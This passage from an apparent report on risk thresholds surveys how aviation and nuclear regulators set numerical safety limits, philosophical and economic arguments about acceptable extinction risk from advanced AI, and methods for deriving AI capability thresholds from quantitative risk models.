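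The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. This would also avoid a difficulty for Rudner, that people use the same finding for different purposes. A 2% chance that a model gives dangerously wrong answers about medicine may be tolerable in a video game but not in a hospital. A scientist who accepted or rejected the claim that the model is reliable would be choosing one standard for both.

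Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the claim that the probability is 2%, and so has judged that the evidence for that figure is good enough. That is true, but the scientist can reduce the problem by reporting a range and stating the assumptions behind it. Somebody still has to decide which assumptions are worth checking and when to stop testing. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

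Jeffrey's reply works best for a researcher who has no decision to make. The testers at an AI company could follow it by reporting a 2% chance that a system is unsafe, without recommending anything. The person who receives the report must still decide whether to deploy the system, and either choice implies a view about whether 2% is low enough. Ordering more tests also implies such a view, because delay has drawbacks too. Jeffrey's division of labour therefore keeps the testers' values out of the decision only if someone else has the authority to make that value judgement.

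## Where did the risk limits for aircraft and nuclear plants come from?

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have long had to decide what probability of disaster is acceptable, and they have published their answers as numbers. They mostly started from risks people already faced, then added assumptions, policy choices and round figures.

### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation regulators call a failure catastrophic if it would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. The average probability of each such failure should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. An appendix to the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces this limit to Concorde, the supersonic airliner.

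In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours. They couldn't practically add up every hazard to prove this, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowed accident rate equally among them.

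| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents from all causes | 1 per million hours | Data, rounded to a power of ten |
| Share caused by aircraft systems | 10% | Rough estimate |
| Limit for all systems together | 1 in 10 million hours | Policy |
| Number of possible catastrophic failures | 100 | Assumed round number |
| Limit for each failure | 1 in a billion hours | Division into equal shares |

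The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the third step differently. By its count, aircraft systems caused four accidents per 10 million hours, and regulators chose a limit of one because they wanted flying to become safer. That would cut the accident rate by three-quarters, whereas on the FAA's account the limit only keeps new aircraft from being worse than existing ones. Both accounts lead to one in a billion, so the number alone does not show whether regulators wanted to improve safety or only maintain it.

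The limit depends as much on the assumption of 100 possible catastrophic failures as on the accident data. If an aircraft had 300 such failures, each exactly at the limit, its systems would cause about three accidents per 10 million hours, three times the rate the regulators intended.

The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the values because aircraft in service are still acceptably safe. That is a good reason to keep the whole approach, but it is weaker evidence for the values themselves, because regulators also require fail-safe design, in which no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. The FAA adds that the values are not its goals for accident rates, and that meeting the one-in-a-billion limit isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

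### The American nuclear safety goals

For decades, American regulators approved nuclear plants without calculating the risk that remained. They had no way to calculate it until 1975, when the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a large study of reactor accidents. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes how the agency then arrived at its numerical safety goals.

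Some early proposals set the same frequency limit for different kinds of accident. In 1973, staff at the NRC's predecessor suggested that a serious accident, defined as one that exposed people to more than a set dose of radiation, should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. In 1976, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed the same limit for accidents as bad as the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner.

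After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, two official inquiries told the NRC to state its safety objectives more clearly. Under the policy it adopted in 1986, nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health. Their risk to society should not add significantly to other risks, and should be comparable to or lower than that of other ways of generating electricity.

The NRC defined these goals relative to other risks. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of a fatal cancer from all other causes. Industry guidance endorsed by the NRC converts these goals to yearly limits of 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for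 fatal cancer. Those limits imply yearly background risks of about 1 in 2,000 for fatal accidents and 1 in 500 for fatal cancer.

The background risks come from data, but the NRC chose the 0.1% as a matter of policy. It considered 0.1% low enough that people near a plant would have no special concern, but acknowledged that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. Many people in the industry wanted 1%. The NRC's reasoning is a decent argument for a small percentage, but it would support 0.05% or 0.2% about as well.

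Tying the limit to other risks also has an odd result. If safer cars halved the number of accidental deaths, the permitted risk from a reactor would halve too, even if neither the benefits of nuclear power nor the cost of making reactors safer had changed.

The NRC's staff usually use two frequencies as proxies for the health goals, because the consequences of an accident are especially hard to calculate.

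| Event | Limit per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt death from a reactor accident, average person within 1 mile | 1 in 2 million | Accident statistics and the 0.1% policy |
| Cancer death from plant operation, average person within 10 miles | 1 in 500,000 | Cancer statistics and the 0.1% policy |
| Severe damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor | Judgement, with several reasons |
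| Large release of radiation before people nearby can evacuate | 1 in 100,000 per reactor | Estimated from the prompt-death goal |

People supported the 1 in 10,000 figure for different reasons. An industry group wanted accidents like Three Mile Island to happen no more than about once in several decades across all the reactors it expected the country to build. General Atomic related the figure to the projected lifetime of the whole American nuclear programme. The advisory committee thought it would be difficult to show with much confidence that a reactor was far safer than that. If a country had 100 reactors, all exactly at this limit, the chance of at least one damaged core in 40 years would be about 33%.

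The limit of 1 in 100,000 has a clearer derivation. The NRC had first proposed that a "large release" of radiation should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, without defining "large". Its staff tried to define it, but gave up in 1993 after concluding that any definition would make the one-in-a-million limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals. They later used existing risk studies to estimate how rare large early releases would have to be to meet the goal for prompt deaths.

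None of these numbers alone determines whether a plant gets a licence. The NRC said in 1990 that risk calculations were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements, so it uses the goals mainly to judge whether its regulations are strict enough. This resembles the indirect role that Koessler and colleagues recommend for risk thresholds in AI.

The goals also cover only harm to health. The NRC considered a goal for contaminated land but never adopted one, even after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. A plant could therefore meet every goal even if an accident there would make a large area uninhabitable.

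### The British limits and ALARP

Britain sets two risk limits and applies a cost-benefit calculation to risks between them. Koessler and colleagues report that, in the nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, developed this framework for nuclear power stations in 1988 and extended it to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

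The HSE explained its limits by comparing them with familiar risks. It set the most that workers should ordinarily face at 1 in 1,000 a year, about the risk for the most exposed groups in dangerous industries such as mining. It made the limit for the public ten times stricter, at 1 in 10,000, because other people impose the risk on them. This was close to the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The lower limit of 1 in a million was about the risk of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home, which few people worry about. These comparisons use real statistics, but the factor of ten is a policy choice and all three limits are powers of ten.

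The HSE warned that it did not apply exactly the same limits to every industry, because people accept some hazards more readily than others. Companies outside the nuclear industry now widely use the 2001 document. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues) criticises how these companies use such targets.

Between the two limits, a risk is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites that handle large amounts of dangerous substances. The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from the English case *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949). Part of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner. The law required mine owners to make roadways secure unless this was not reasonably practicable, and the Coal Board argued that supporting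 all its roadways would cost too much.

The Coal Board lost. Lord Justice Asquith held that an owner must remove a risk unless the owner can show a "gross disproportion" between the risk and the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, with the risk insignificant next to that sacrifice. The owner therefore has the burden of proof, and a safety measure can be compulsory even when the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the benefit.

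Suppose 2,000 people live near a chemical plant, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in an accident there. A new safety system would halve that risk for 25 years, preventing 0.25 deaths on average. If society values preventing a death at £2 million, the system is worth £500,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it at a price of £1 million. If "gross disproportion" begins when the cost is three times the benefit, ALARP would require the company to buy it at any price up to £1.5 million.

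All the figures in that example are invented, including the factor of three. The HSE has never set a single factor for all cases. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the 1980s, British nuclear inspectors suggested factors ranging from 2 for low risks to the public to 10 for high ones. Using a larger factor for larger risks makes the standard gradually stricter as a risk approaches the upper limit, but the factors are judgements.

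If the plant's neighbours instead had a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying each year, the company would have to reduce the risk or stop operating, whatever the cost. At 1 in 2 million, the HSE would not normally ask the company to reduce the risk further. The upper limit prevents a company from leaving a few people in great danger because they would be expensive to protect, which a calculation of total costs and benefits could permit. The lower limit saves everyone the work of analysing trivial risks.

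ALARP combines conventional and derived thresholds. The outer limits stay fixed, but the risk level a company must reach between them depends on the cost of safety measures. If a cheaper safety system becomes available, a plant that complied last year may have to improve, even though its risk has not changed.

### At least as safe as the existing system

European transport regulators have another rule that needs no fixed number. French railway engineers call it *globalement au moins aussi bon*, meaning "overall at least as good". A new system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. For example, a driverless metro could have more door accidents than the old trains if collisions fell by enough to make up for them.

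This rule can improve safety over time. Each system that is safer than the last becomes the standard for the next one, so designers can't trade away earlier progress. It also avoids an argument about how much a life is worth. But the rule depends on the existing system being safe enough, without justifying that assumption. The FAA's account of the Concorde limit has the same weakness, since the regulators started from the existing accident rate.

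The rule is easiest to apply when the new system does the same job as the old one. A regulator could compare a self-driving taxi with human-driven taxis. A general-purpose AI model does many jobs, some of which nobody did before, so the right comparison is much less clear.

### Does accepting a risk make it acceptable?

Most of these limits assume that the risks people live with are a guide to the risks they should accept. The engineer Chauncey Starr tried to turn this idea into a method in a 1969 article in *Science*, "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk". He reasoned that society finds a reasonable balance between risks and benefits through trial and error, so past behaviour should reveal which risks people accept.

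Starr compared the risk of death per hour of various activities with their benefits, which he estimated from what people spent on an activity or how much it added to their income. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them. He also found that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

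Starr later applied similar reasoning to nuclear power. In 1981 he proposed that each person's risk of death should be at most 1 in 10,000 per year, about the level of routine risks that people normally accept, according to the NRC. He wanted designers to aim much lower, at about a hundredth of the smallest risk from natural hazards, to leave a margin for errors in the calculations.

Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues challenged the method in "How Safe Is Safe Enough?" (1978). They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and to judge an acceptable level of risk for each. The participants generally considered existing risks too high. Their ratings showed little relationship between an activity's current risk and its benefit, although they would accept more risk from more beneficial activities.

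These results suggest that people can put up with a risk without finding it acceptable. They may not know how large it is, or may have no affordable alternative. Someone who drives to work on a dangerous road because there is no bus has not agreed that the road is safe enough. Under Starr's method, that person's driving would still count as evidence that they accept the risk.

The survey's participants were not a representative sample of the public, and they could ask for more safety without giving anything up, whereas behaviour at least reflects real trade-offs. Still, the objection weakens any limit that relies only on comparison with familiar risks. Traffic deaths can show that a 1 in 10,000 risk is familiar, but a regulator needs a further argument that people should have to accept the same risk from a power station.

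### Can AI regulators borrow these limits?

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD discussed thresholds with AI developers and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's account of the discussion lists reasons why limits like those for aircraft and nuclear plants would be difficult to set for AI. Like Koessler and colleagues, participants cited the shortage of past incidents and the wide range of uses. They also pointed out that frontier systems are constantly changing.

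Aviation and nuclear regulators have made exceptions for risks they could not quantify. The FAA does not apply its probability limits to escape slides and emergency lighting, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine the probabilities. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. Some of the main worries about AI are more like these exceptions than like a failing engine part, because they involve unpredictable situations or people who deliberately cause harm.

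Aviation's units of risk don't transfer easily to AI. Aviation regulators limit risk per flight hour, and an aircraft can fly at most 24 hours a day. If people used an AI system for a total of 100 million hours a day and it caused a disaster once in a billion hours, there would be a disaster every ten days on average. An annual limit for the whole system would avoid this problem, but regulators would have to choose a new number, decide what kind of disaster it covers, and determine whether any test could show that a system meets it.

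Some participants at the summit objected that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. The industry's history partly supports them. The British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed a numerical safety criterion for reactors in 1967, eight years before the first major study that could estimate the risk. Proposing limits early gave people something specific to criticise, and the NRC revised its goals several times before adopting them. So immature risk estimates are a poor reason to postpone discussing AI thresholds.

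The NRC's final policy came 19 years after Farmer's proposal. In the meantime, regulators required strong containment buildings, several independent layers of protection and conservative designs instead of relying on numbers. Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier AI still lacks a stable scientific consensus, partly because the technology changes quickly. An early numerical limit for AI would therefore be most useful as a target for discussion, while developers follow safety rules that do not depend on it.

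The methods behind the limits may be more useful for AI than the numbers. A regulator could set a limit on total risk and divide it among the ways a system might fail, as was done for Concorde, as long as it also checked for causes that could trigger several failures at once. It could follow ALARP by requiring developers to adopt any safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit, even when a model is already below the upper limit. A developer that adopted the one-in-a-billion limit without an equivalent of the fail-safe rule would be relying on a number that the FAA does not consider sufficient by itself, even for aircraft.

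## What threshold follows when the possible loss is a global catastrophe?

Suppose an AI system would bring society $1 trillion in benefits if it is safe but kill everyone if it is unsafe. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that U.S. government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety policies. At that price, 8 billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, and the formula B / (B + L) gives a threshold of about 1 in 80,000.

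The threshold falls much further if the loss includes people who would never be born.

| Who counts | Loss | Threshold for a $1 trillion gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people at $1 million each | $8 quadrillion | 1 in 8,000 |
| 8 billion people at $10 million each | $80 quadrillion | 1 in 80,000 |
| 10<sup>16</sup> future people as well, at $10 million each | $10<sup>23</sup> | 1 in 100 billion |
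| 10<sup>17</sup> future people as well, at $10 million each | $10<sup>24</sup> | 1 in a trillion |

The threshold changes more than a millionfold depending on whether future people are counted, while a tenfold error in the estimated benefits changes it only about tenfold. Testing the system cannot show whether future people should count.

The figure of 10<sup>17</sup> comes from the physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. He assumed that 10 billion people at a time, each living 100 years, could inhabit the Earth for another billion years, which makes 100 million lives a year. If each year's lives counted 1% less than the previous year's, the whole billion years would be worth only about 10 billion lives, and the threshold would be about 1 in 180,000. Kent sees no good reason to value an unknown person in the future less than an unknown person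 alive today. He points out that British guidelines on nuclear waste gave future people at least as much protection as those alive at the time.

### The atomic bomb and the colliders

In the 1940s, physicists developing the US atomic bomb at Los Alamos considered whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. In 1959, the writer Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. She reported him as saying that he would not have gone ahead if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

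Kent doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced the figure of three in a million. The physicists' report argued that a runaway reaction was unreasonable to expect, but did not estimate its probability. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, suggested to Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large". But as far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected the article, so Kent infers that Compton did give the figure and thought it was roughly the highest risk he could accept.

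Kent found no argument for that level of risk. The world then had about 2.3 billion people, so the risk amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths. That might have seemed tolerable in a war that killed tens of millions, but only to someone who ignored future generations.

Scientists faced a similar question in 1999, before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people feared that it could create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would set off a reaction and consume the Earth. Two groups of physicists (Busza et al. and Dar et al.) gave theoretical reasons why this was extremely unlikely. They also used astronomical evidence to calculate upper bounds on the risk. Cosmic rays have caused comparable collisions for billions of years, yet the Moon has survived and stars are not turning into strange matter at any noticeable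 rate.

Dar and colleagues' main bound for ten years of experiments was 1 in 50 million. Busza and colleagues' bounds ranged from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on their assumptions. Kent multiplied these figures by the world's population, then about 6 billion. A bound of 1 in 50 million allowed up to 120 expected deaths, and a bound of 1 in 100,000 allowed up to 60,000.

Kent thinks the government would clearly have refused to authorise RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. On the usual assumption that people are averse to risk, a gamble with 120 expected deaths is at least as bad as 120 certain ones. It is hard to see how to compare a small chance of a huge loss with a smaller, certain loss without multiplying the probability bound by the global population, although the leader of a panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called that calculation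 "absurd".

The physicists had made some odd claims about their bounds. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, over which their bound would have allowed about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. Busza and colleagues at first described a bound of roughly 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised them, they removed the reassurance and said they were not trying to decide what limit was acceptable.

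These figures were upper bounds, and the true risk may have been zero. Kent did not dispute the theoretical arguments, but he warned in a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "far from negligible" when the Earth is at stake. His main complaint was that nobody had argued for an acceptable level of risk before declaring the experiment safe.

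Kent derived a threshold from British policy on nuclear waste, which he read as ruling out a risk above 1 in a million per year of killing about five people. To keep expected deaths equally low, the risk of killing everyone would have to be below about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> per year. If 10<sup>17</sup> future lives count too, the limit falls to 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> per year.

However, the waste policy limited the risk to the most exposed individuals. A yearly extinction risk of 1 in a million would expose each person on Earth to no more risk than the policy allowed for those individuals. Applying the individual limit to extinction therefore gives a threshold a billion times more lenient than matching the policy's expected deaths. Kent has a good reason to prefer expected deaths, since the number of people who die surely matters, but the policy alone does not require his figure.

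Some people involved in collider policy discussed an "asteroid test", which would accept an artificial extinction risk if it were smaller than the natural risk from asteroids of about 1 in a billion per year. Kent replies that an unavoidable risk does not justify adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year would get little sympathy for pointing out that many more die of natural causes.

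### How much extinction risk would faster growth justify?

Kent's limits leave out benefits, and he accepts that this criticism is partly fair. For AI the benefits could be enormous. The economist Charles Jones weighs them against the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023). In his main model, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, but adopting it carries a one-time risk of killing everyone immediately. He finds the risk at which expected welfare is the same with and without AI. This threshold is again B / (B + L), measured in welfare instead of dollars.

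The threshold depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones describes with a number, γ. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, however rich people already are. Higher values of γ represent more risk-averse utility, under which welfare approaches a ceiling that no amount of wealth can exceed.

| Utility | 10% growth | Infinite consumption immediately | 10% growth and life expectancy of 200 instead of 100 |
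|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly logarithmic (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even the lowest of these cutoffs is about 1,500 times the opening example's threshold of 1 in 80,000, because Jones assumes a much larger gain. A cutoff of 4.9% implies that AI's benefits are worth about 5% of everything people would lose. If the loss is $80 quadrillion, the gain is about $4 quadrillion, or 4,000 times the $1 trillion in the example.

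Longer lives raise the cutoff so much because the ceiling on the value of consumption doesn't limit the value of extra years. Someone who is already rich gains little from more money but can still gain a lot from another century of life.

In a simpler version of the model, people choose how long to use AI, and each year of use adds a 1% risk of extinction. With logarithmic utility, they should use it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should not use AI at all in either case. Jones calls both yearly risks "completely made up", so the model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for choosing a threshold.

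Caring more about the future can raise or lower the cutoff. If AI does not extend lives, the cutoff falls towards zero as Jones discounts the future less. If AI does extend lives, future generations benefit too. Someone who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting would then accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to double life expectancy, assuming the same number of people are born each year.

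That result depends on treating a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, as Jones acknowledges. Many people would reject that assumption. Those who think extinction is worse, because it also prevents everything that would have followed, would want lower cutoffs.

A risk below the cutoff may still be worth reducing. In his later paper, Jones calculates that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US GDP per person. His central case assumes a 1% extinction risk over ten years and that spending could eliminate half of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP each year on reducing the risk. The average optimal spending across many combinations of assumptions is above 8% of GDP, and most combinations justify at least 1%, even when future generations are given no weight.

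The exceptions are mainly cases in which the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Estimates of how much spending would reduce the risk are guesses, because there are no past extinctions to check them against. The central case assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk. Still, the argument supports applying something like ALARP to risks below the cutoff.

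### Why Bostrom's 97% is not a launch threshold

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gets a much higher cutoff by counting only people who are already alive. He assumes they have an average of 40 years left to live, which would rise to about 1,400 if superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would therefore increase their life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%.

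The 97% applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. If safety research reduces the risk over time, waiting can be better, even though people die in the meantime. Bostrom's simplest timing model gives a formula for the best delay, from which one can calculate the risk at launch.

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
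| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Even someone who accepts all of Bostrom's assumptions should refuse to launch at a 50% risk if research would halve that risk within a year. He also considers safety tests, risk aversion and a preference for earlier benefits. Most versions of his analysis favour short delays, often months or a few years. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have the finished system to study, so he suggests moving quickly towards that point and then being ready to pause before full deployment. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

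In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The paper's most important restriction is that it leaves out future generations, which Bostrom says he will consider in later work.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) compares the danger from AI with other threats to humanity's survival. In the model, delaying launch is worthwhile as long as a year of safety research removes more extinction risk than the other threats add. If those threats have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and research cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to about 1%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

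Such models are also easy to get wrong. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses, but Houlden reported in 2025 that a coding error had affected the results. In the corrected results, some pauses were worthwhile after all.

### Limits that researchers have proposed for AI

Computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a much stricter limit. He says in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) that if people accept a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. According to a column by Koch in *The New World*, he wants developers to be required to show that the risk of losing control is below a defined threshold before they deploy a product.

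Russell justifies his threshold by consistency with nuclear safety, but the comparison does not support his exact figures. He starts from a 1 in 10 million chance of a meltdown. Koch gives the accepted chance as 1 in a million, and the American goal for severe core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, 1,000 times higher than Russell's figure. Russell then sets the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times lower than the one for a meltdown, although extinction would kill far more than 100 times as many people. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, equal expected deaths would require an extinction limit of about 1 in 80 trillion. The comparison is a good argument that extinction should be much less likely than a meltdown, but the factor of 10 to 100 is a judgement.

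Beth Barnes, who heads METR, objects to even a 1% risk of destroying civilisation. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* quotes her as saying that it is "not worth imposing whole number percentage risks" of this to get AI's benefits sooner. She expects most of the world to agree, even those who care only about people alive today.

The word "sooner" matters because it means the alternative to a risky launch is a later one. Bostrom counts about 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year. If AI prevented all deaths from the day it arrived, a one-year delay that removed a 1% risk of extinction would lose 62 million lives and save 80 million on average. Barnes would be right even on that very optimistic assumption. If removing the same risk took ten years, the delay would lose far more lives than it saved among people now alive, so her view would depend on less optimistic assumptions about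 AI or on the value of future generations.

### Does expected value break down?

A threshold that falls to zero when the possible loss is unlimited could, if applied consistently, rule out many ordinary activities as well as AI. Kent calls this worry premature until someone identifies real cases where a strict policy is unworkable.

A better reply is that withholding AI can also put the future at risk. Suppose a system would reduce the chance of extinction from other causes by 0.5 percentage points. The value of future generations then counts in both the gain and the loss, and when it is large enough to outweigh everything else, it largely cancels out. The threshold is about 0.5%, whether there would be 10<sup>16</sup> future people or 10<sup>30</sup>. The weakness of this reply is that somebody has to estimate the 0.5 points, and an enthusiastic developer could justify almost any launch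 by claiming that its system would probably prevent extinction from another cause.

Delay can also be dangerous. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause might move development to military programmes or less cooperative countries. It might also allow computing hardware to accumulate, making later progress more sudden. Russell thinks the heads of the main AI companies each want to "disarm" but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them, according to Fortune (2026). These are strong reasons to doubt that one company's pause would prevent much harm, but weaker reasons for governments to accept a higher risk, since governments could try to stop all the companies together.

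Expected-value calculations also leave out whether the people at risk agreed to it. Russell has compared AI development to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a fatal disease, but a patient usually consents to surgery, whereas whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone. People's interests also differ depending on how long they have left to live. Under Bostrom's timing formula, if safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, someone with four years left would do best to launch at a 70% risk, and someone with 60 years left would do best to wait until the risk fell to 13%.

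Bostrom notes that the 97% could also refer to the expected share of people who die. A launch that was certain to kill 96% of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years each would pass his test, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56. Most people would presumably consider that monstrous. Bostrom argues in defence that the status quo isn't safe either, and that people who die while others wait for safer AI have not agreed to the delay.

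One could account for the lack of consent by giving extra weight to deaths that a launch causes. If each year of life lost that way counted 100 times as much as a year gained, Bostrom's cutoff would still be about 25%, down from 97%. People who think that nobody may impose such a risk on others are asking for a fixed upper limit, like the one the HSE applies regardless of the benefits, and they would need a separate argument for where to set it.

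## Can a threshold for an AI system be calculated from a risk model?

Koessler and colleagues advised companies to choose a risk threshold first, then use a risk model to find the matching capability threshold. Researchers at SaferAI, the group that scored the companies' frameworks, have turned similar advice into a detailed procedure. The procedure can produce capability thresholds and targets for safeguards, but someone must first choose the acceptable level of risk.

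### From a risk tolerance to a test score

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) starts from a risk tolerance, preferably stated as probability times severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to estimate, it allows the tolerance to be stated as the probability of a scenario described in words, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

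The developer then converts the tolerance into two measurable thresholds. One applies to a sign of danger, such as the AI model's score on a hacking test. The other applies to a measure of how well safeguards work, such as how often users get around the AI model's restrictions. Once the developer has fixed the tolerance and one threshold, the risk model determines the other. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, an AI model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, needs a specified level of security to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in damage below 1%.

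In an invented example, 1,000 criminal groups each attempt a certain crime five times a year, 4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victims $1 million. The crime then costs $200 million a year. If the tolerance for added harm from a new AI model is $100 million a year, the success rate can rise to 6%. Experts estimate how capable the model would have to be to raise the rate that far, and that level becomes the capability threshold.

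If safeguards prevented the AI model from being used in half the attempts, the success rate of the other half could rise to 8%, so the developer could release a more capable model. Raising the tolerance to $200 million would also allow an 8% success rate, without any safeguards. The calculation does not determine which tolerance is right.

Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process. Until regulators do, companies should publish their own tolerance and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries, for instance with a cost-benefit analysis. A developer that can't meet the safeguard target would have to stop development until it could.

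### How experts supply the numbers

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method. For cyberattacks, their example lists give 560 combinations, which they cut down by checking which are plausible and which have happened before.
2. Break each scenario into parts that experts can estimate: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that each stage succeeds, and the damage.
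3. Estimate the risk without AI, using past incidents where possible.
4. Choose tests of AI ability that are relevant to each part.
5. Ask experts how an AI model with a given level of ability would change the estimates.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for the total risk.

The fifth step links test scores to harm. Experts consider about five test tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they assume it is the hardest one an AI model can reliably do, then estimate how likely a stage of the attack is to succeed with that model's help. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. They first answer alone, then discuss their answers and revise them.

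In the last step, a computer draws a value for each part from one expert's ranges, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The developer can then claim, for example, that "if a model scores above this level, we are 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year".

Experts may need up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario, so Murray and colleagues also tried replacing them with a language model. They gave the model five fictional expert profiles and averaged its answers. The results closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. This match is encouraging, but it doesn't establish which human group was right.

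They also tested whether a human reviewer would notice bad estimates of the risk without AI. They sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of them deliberately falsified, and he objected to all three. This is a good sign for estimates that experts can compare with experience, but it is weaker evidence of whether experts can predict the effect of an AI model that nobody has used yet.

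The method also simplifies how the parts interact by leaving out the possibility that a higher success rate would attract more attackers. In the invented example, if a rise to 6% also led to 20% more attempts, the added damage would be $160 million instead of $100 million. Murray and colleagues also warn that the method probably underestimates total damage when a few extreme events cause much of it. This is a serious limitation for thresholds meant to prevent catastrophes. They recommend modelling extreme events separately.

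### What Bayesian networks add

A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables in which a change in one alters the probabilities of others. Murray and colleagues already use a simple one to combine their estimates. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to monitor how close an AI model is to a risk threshold as evidence arrives.

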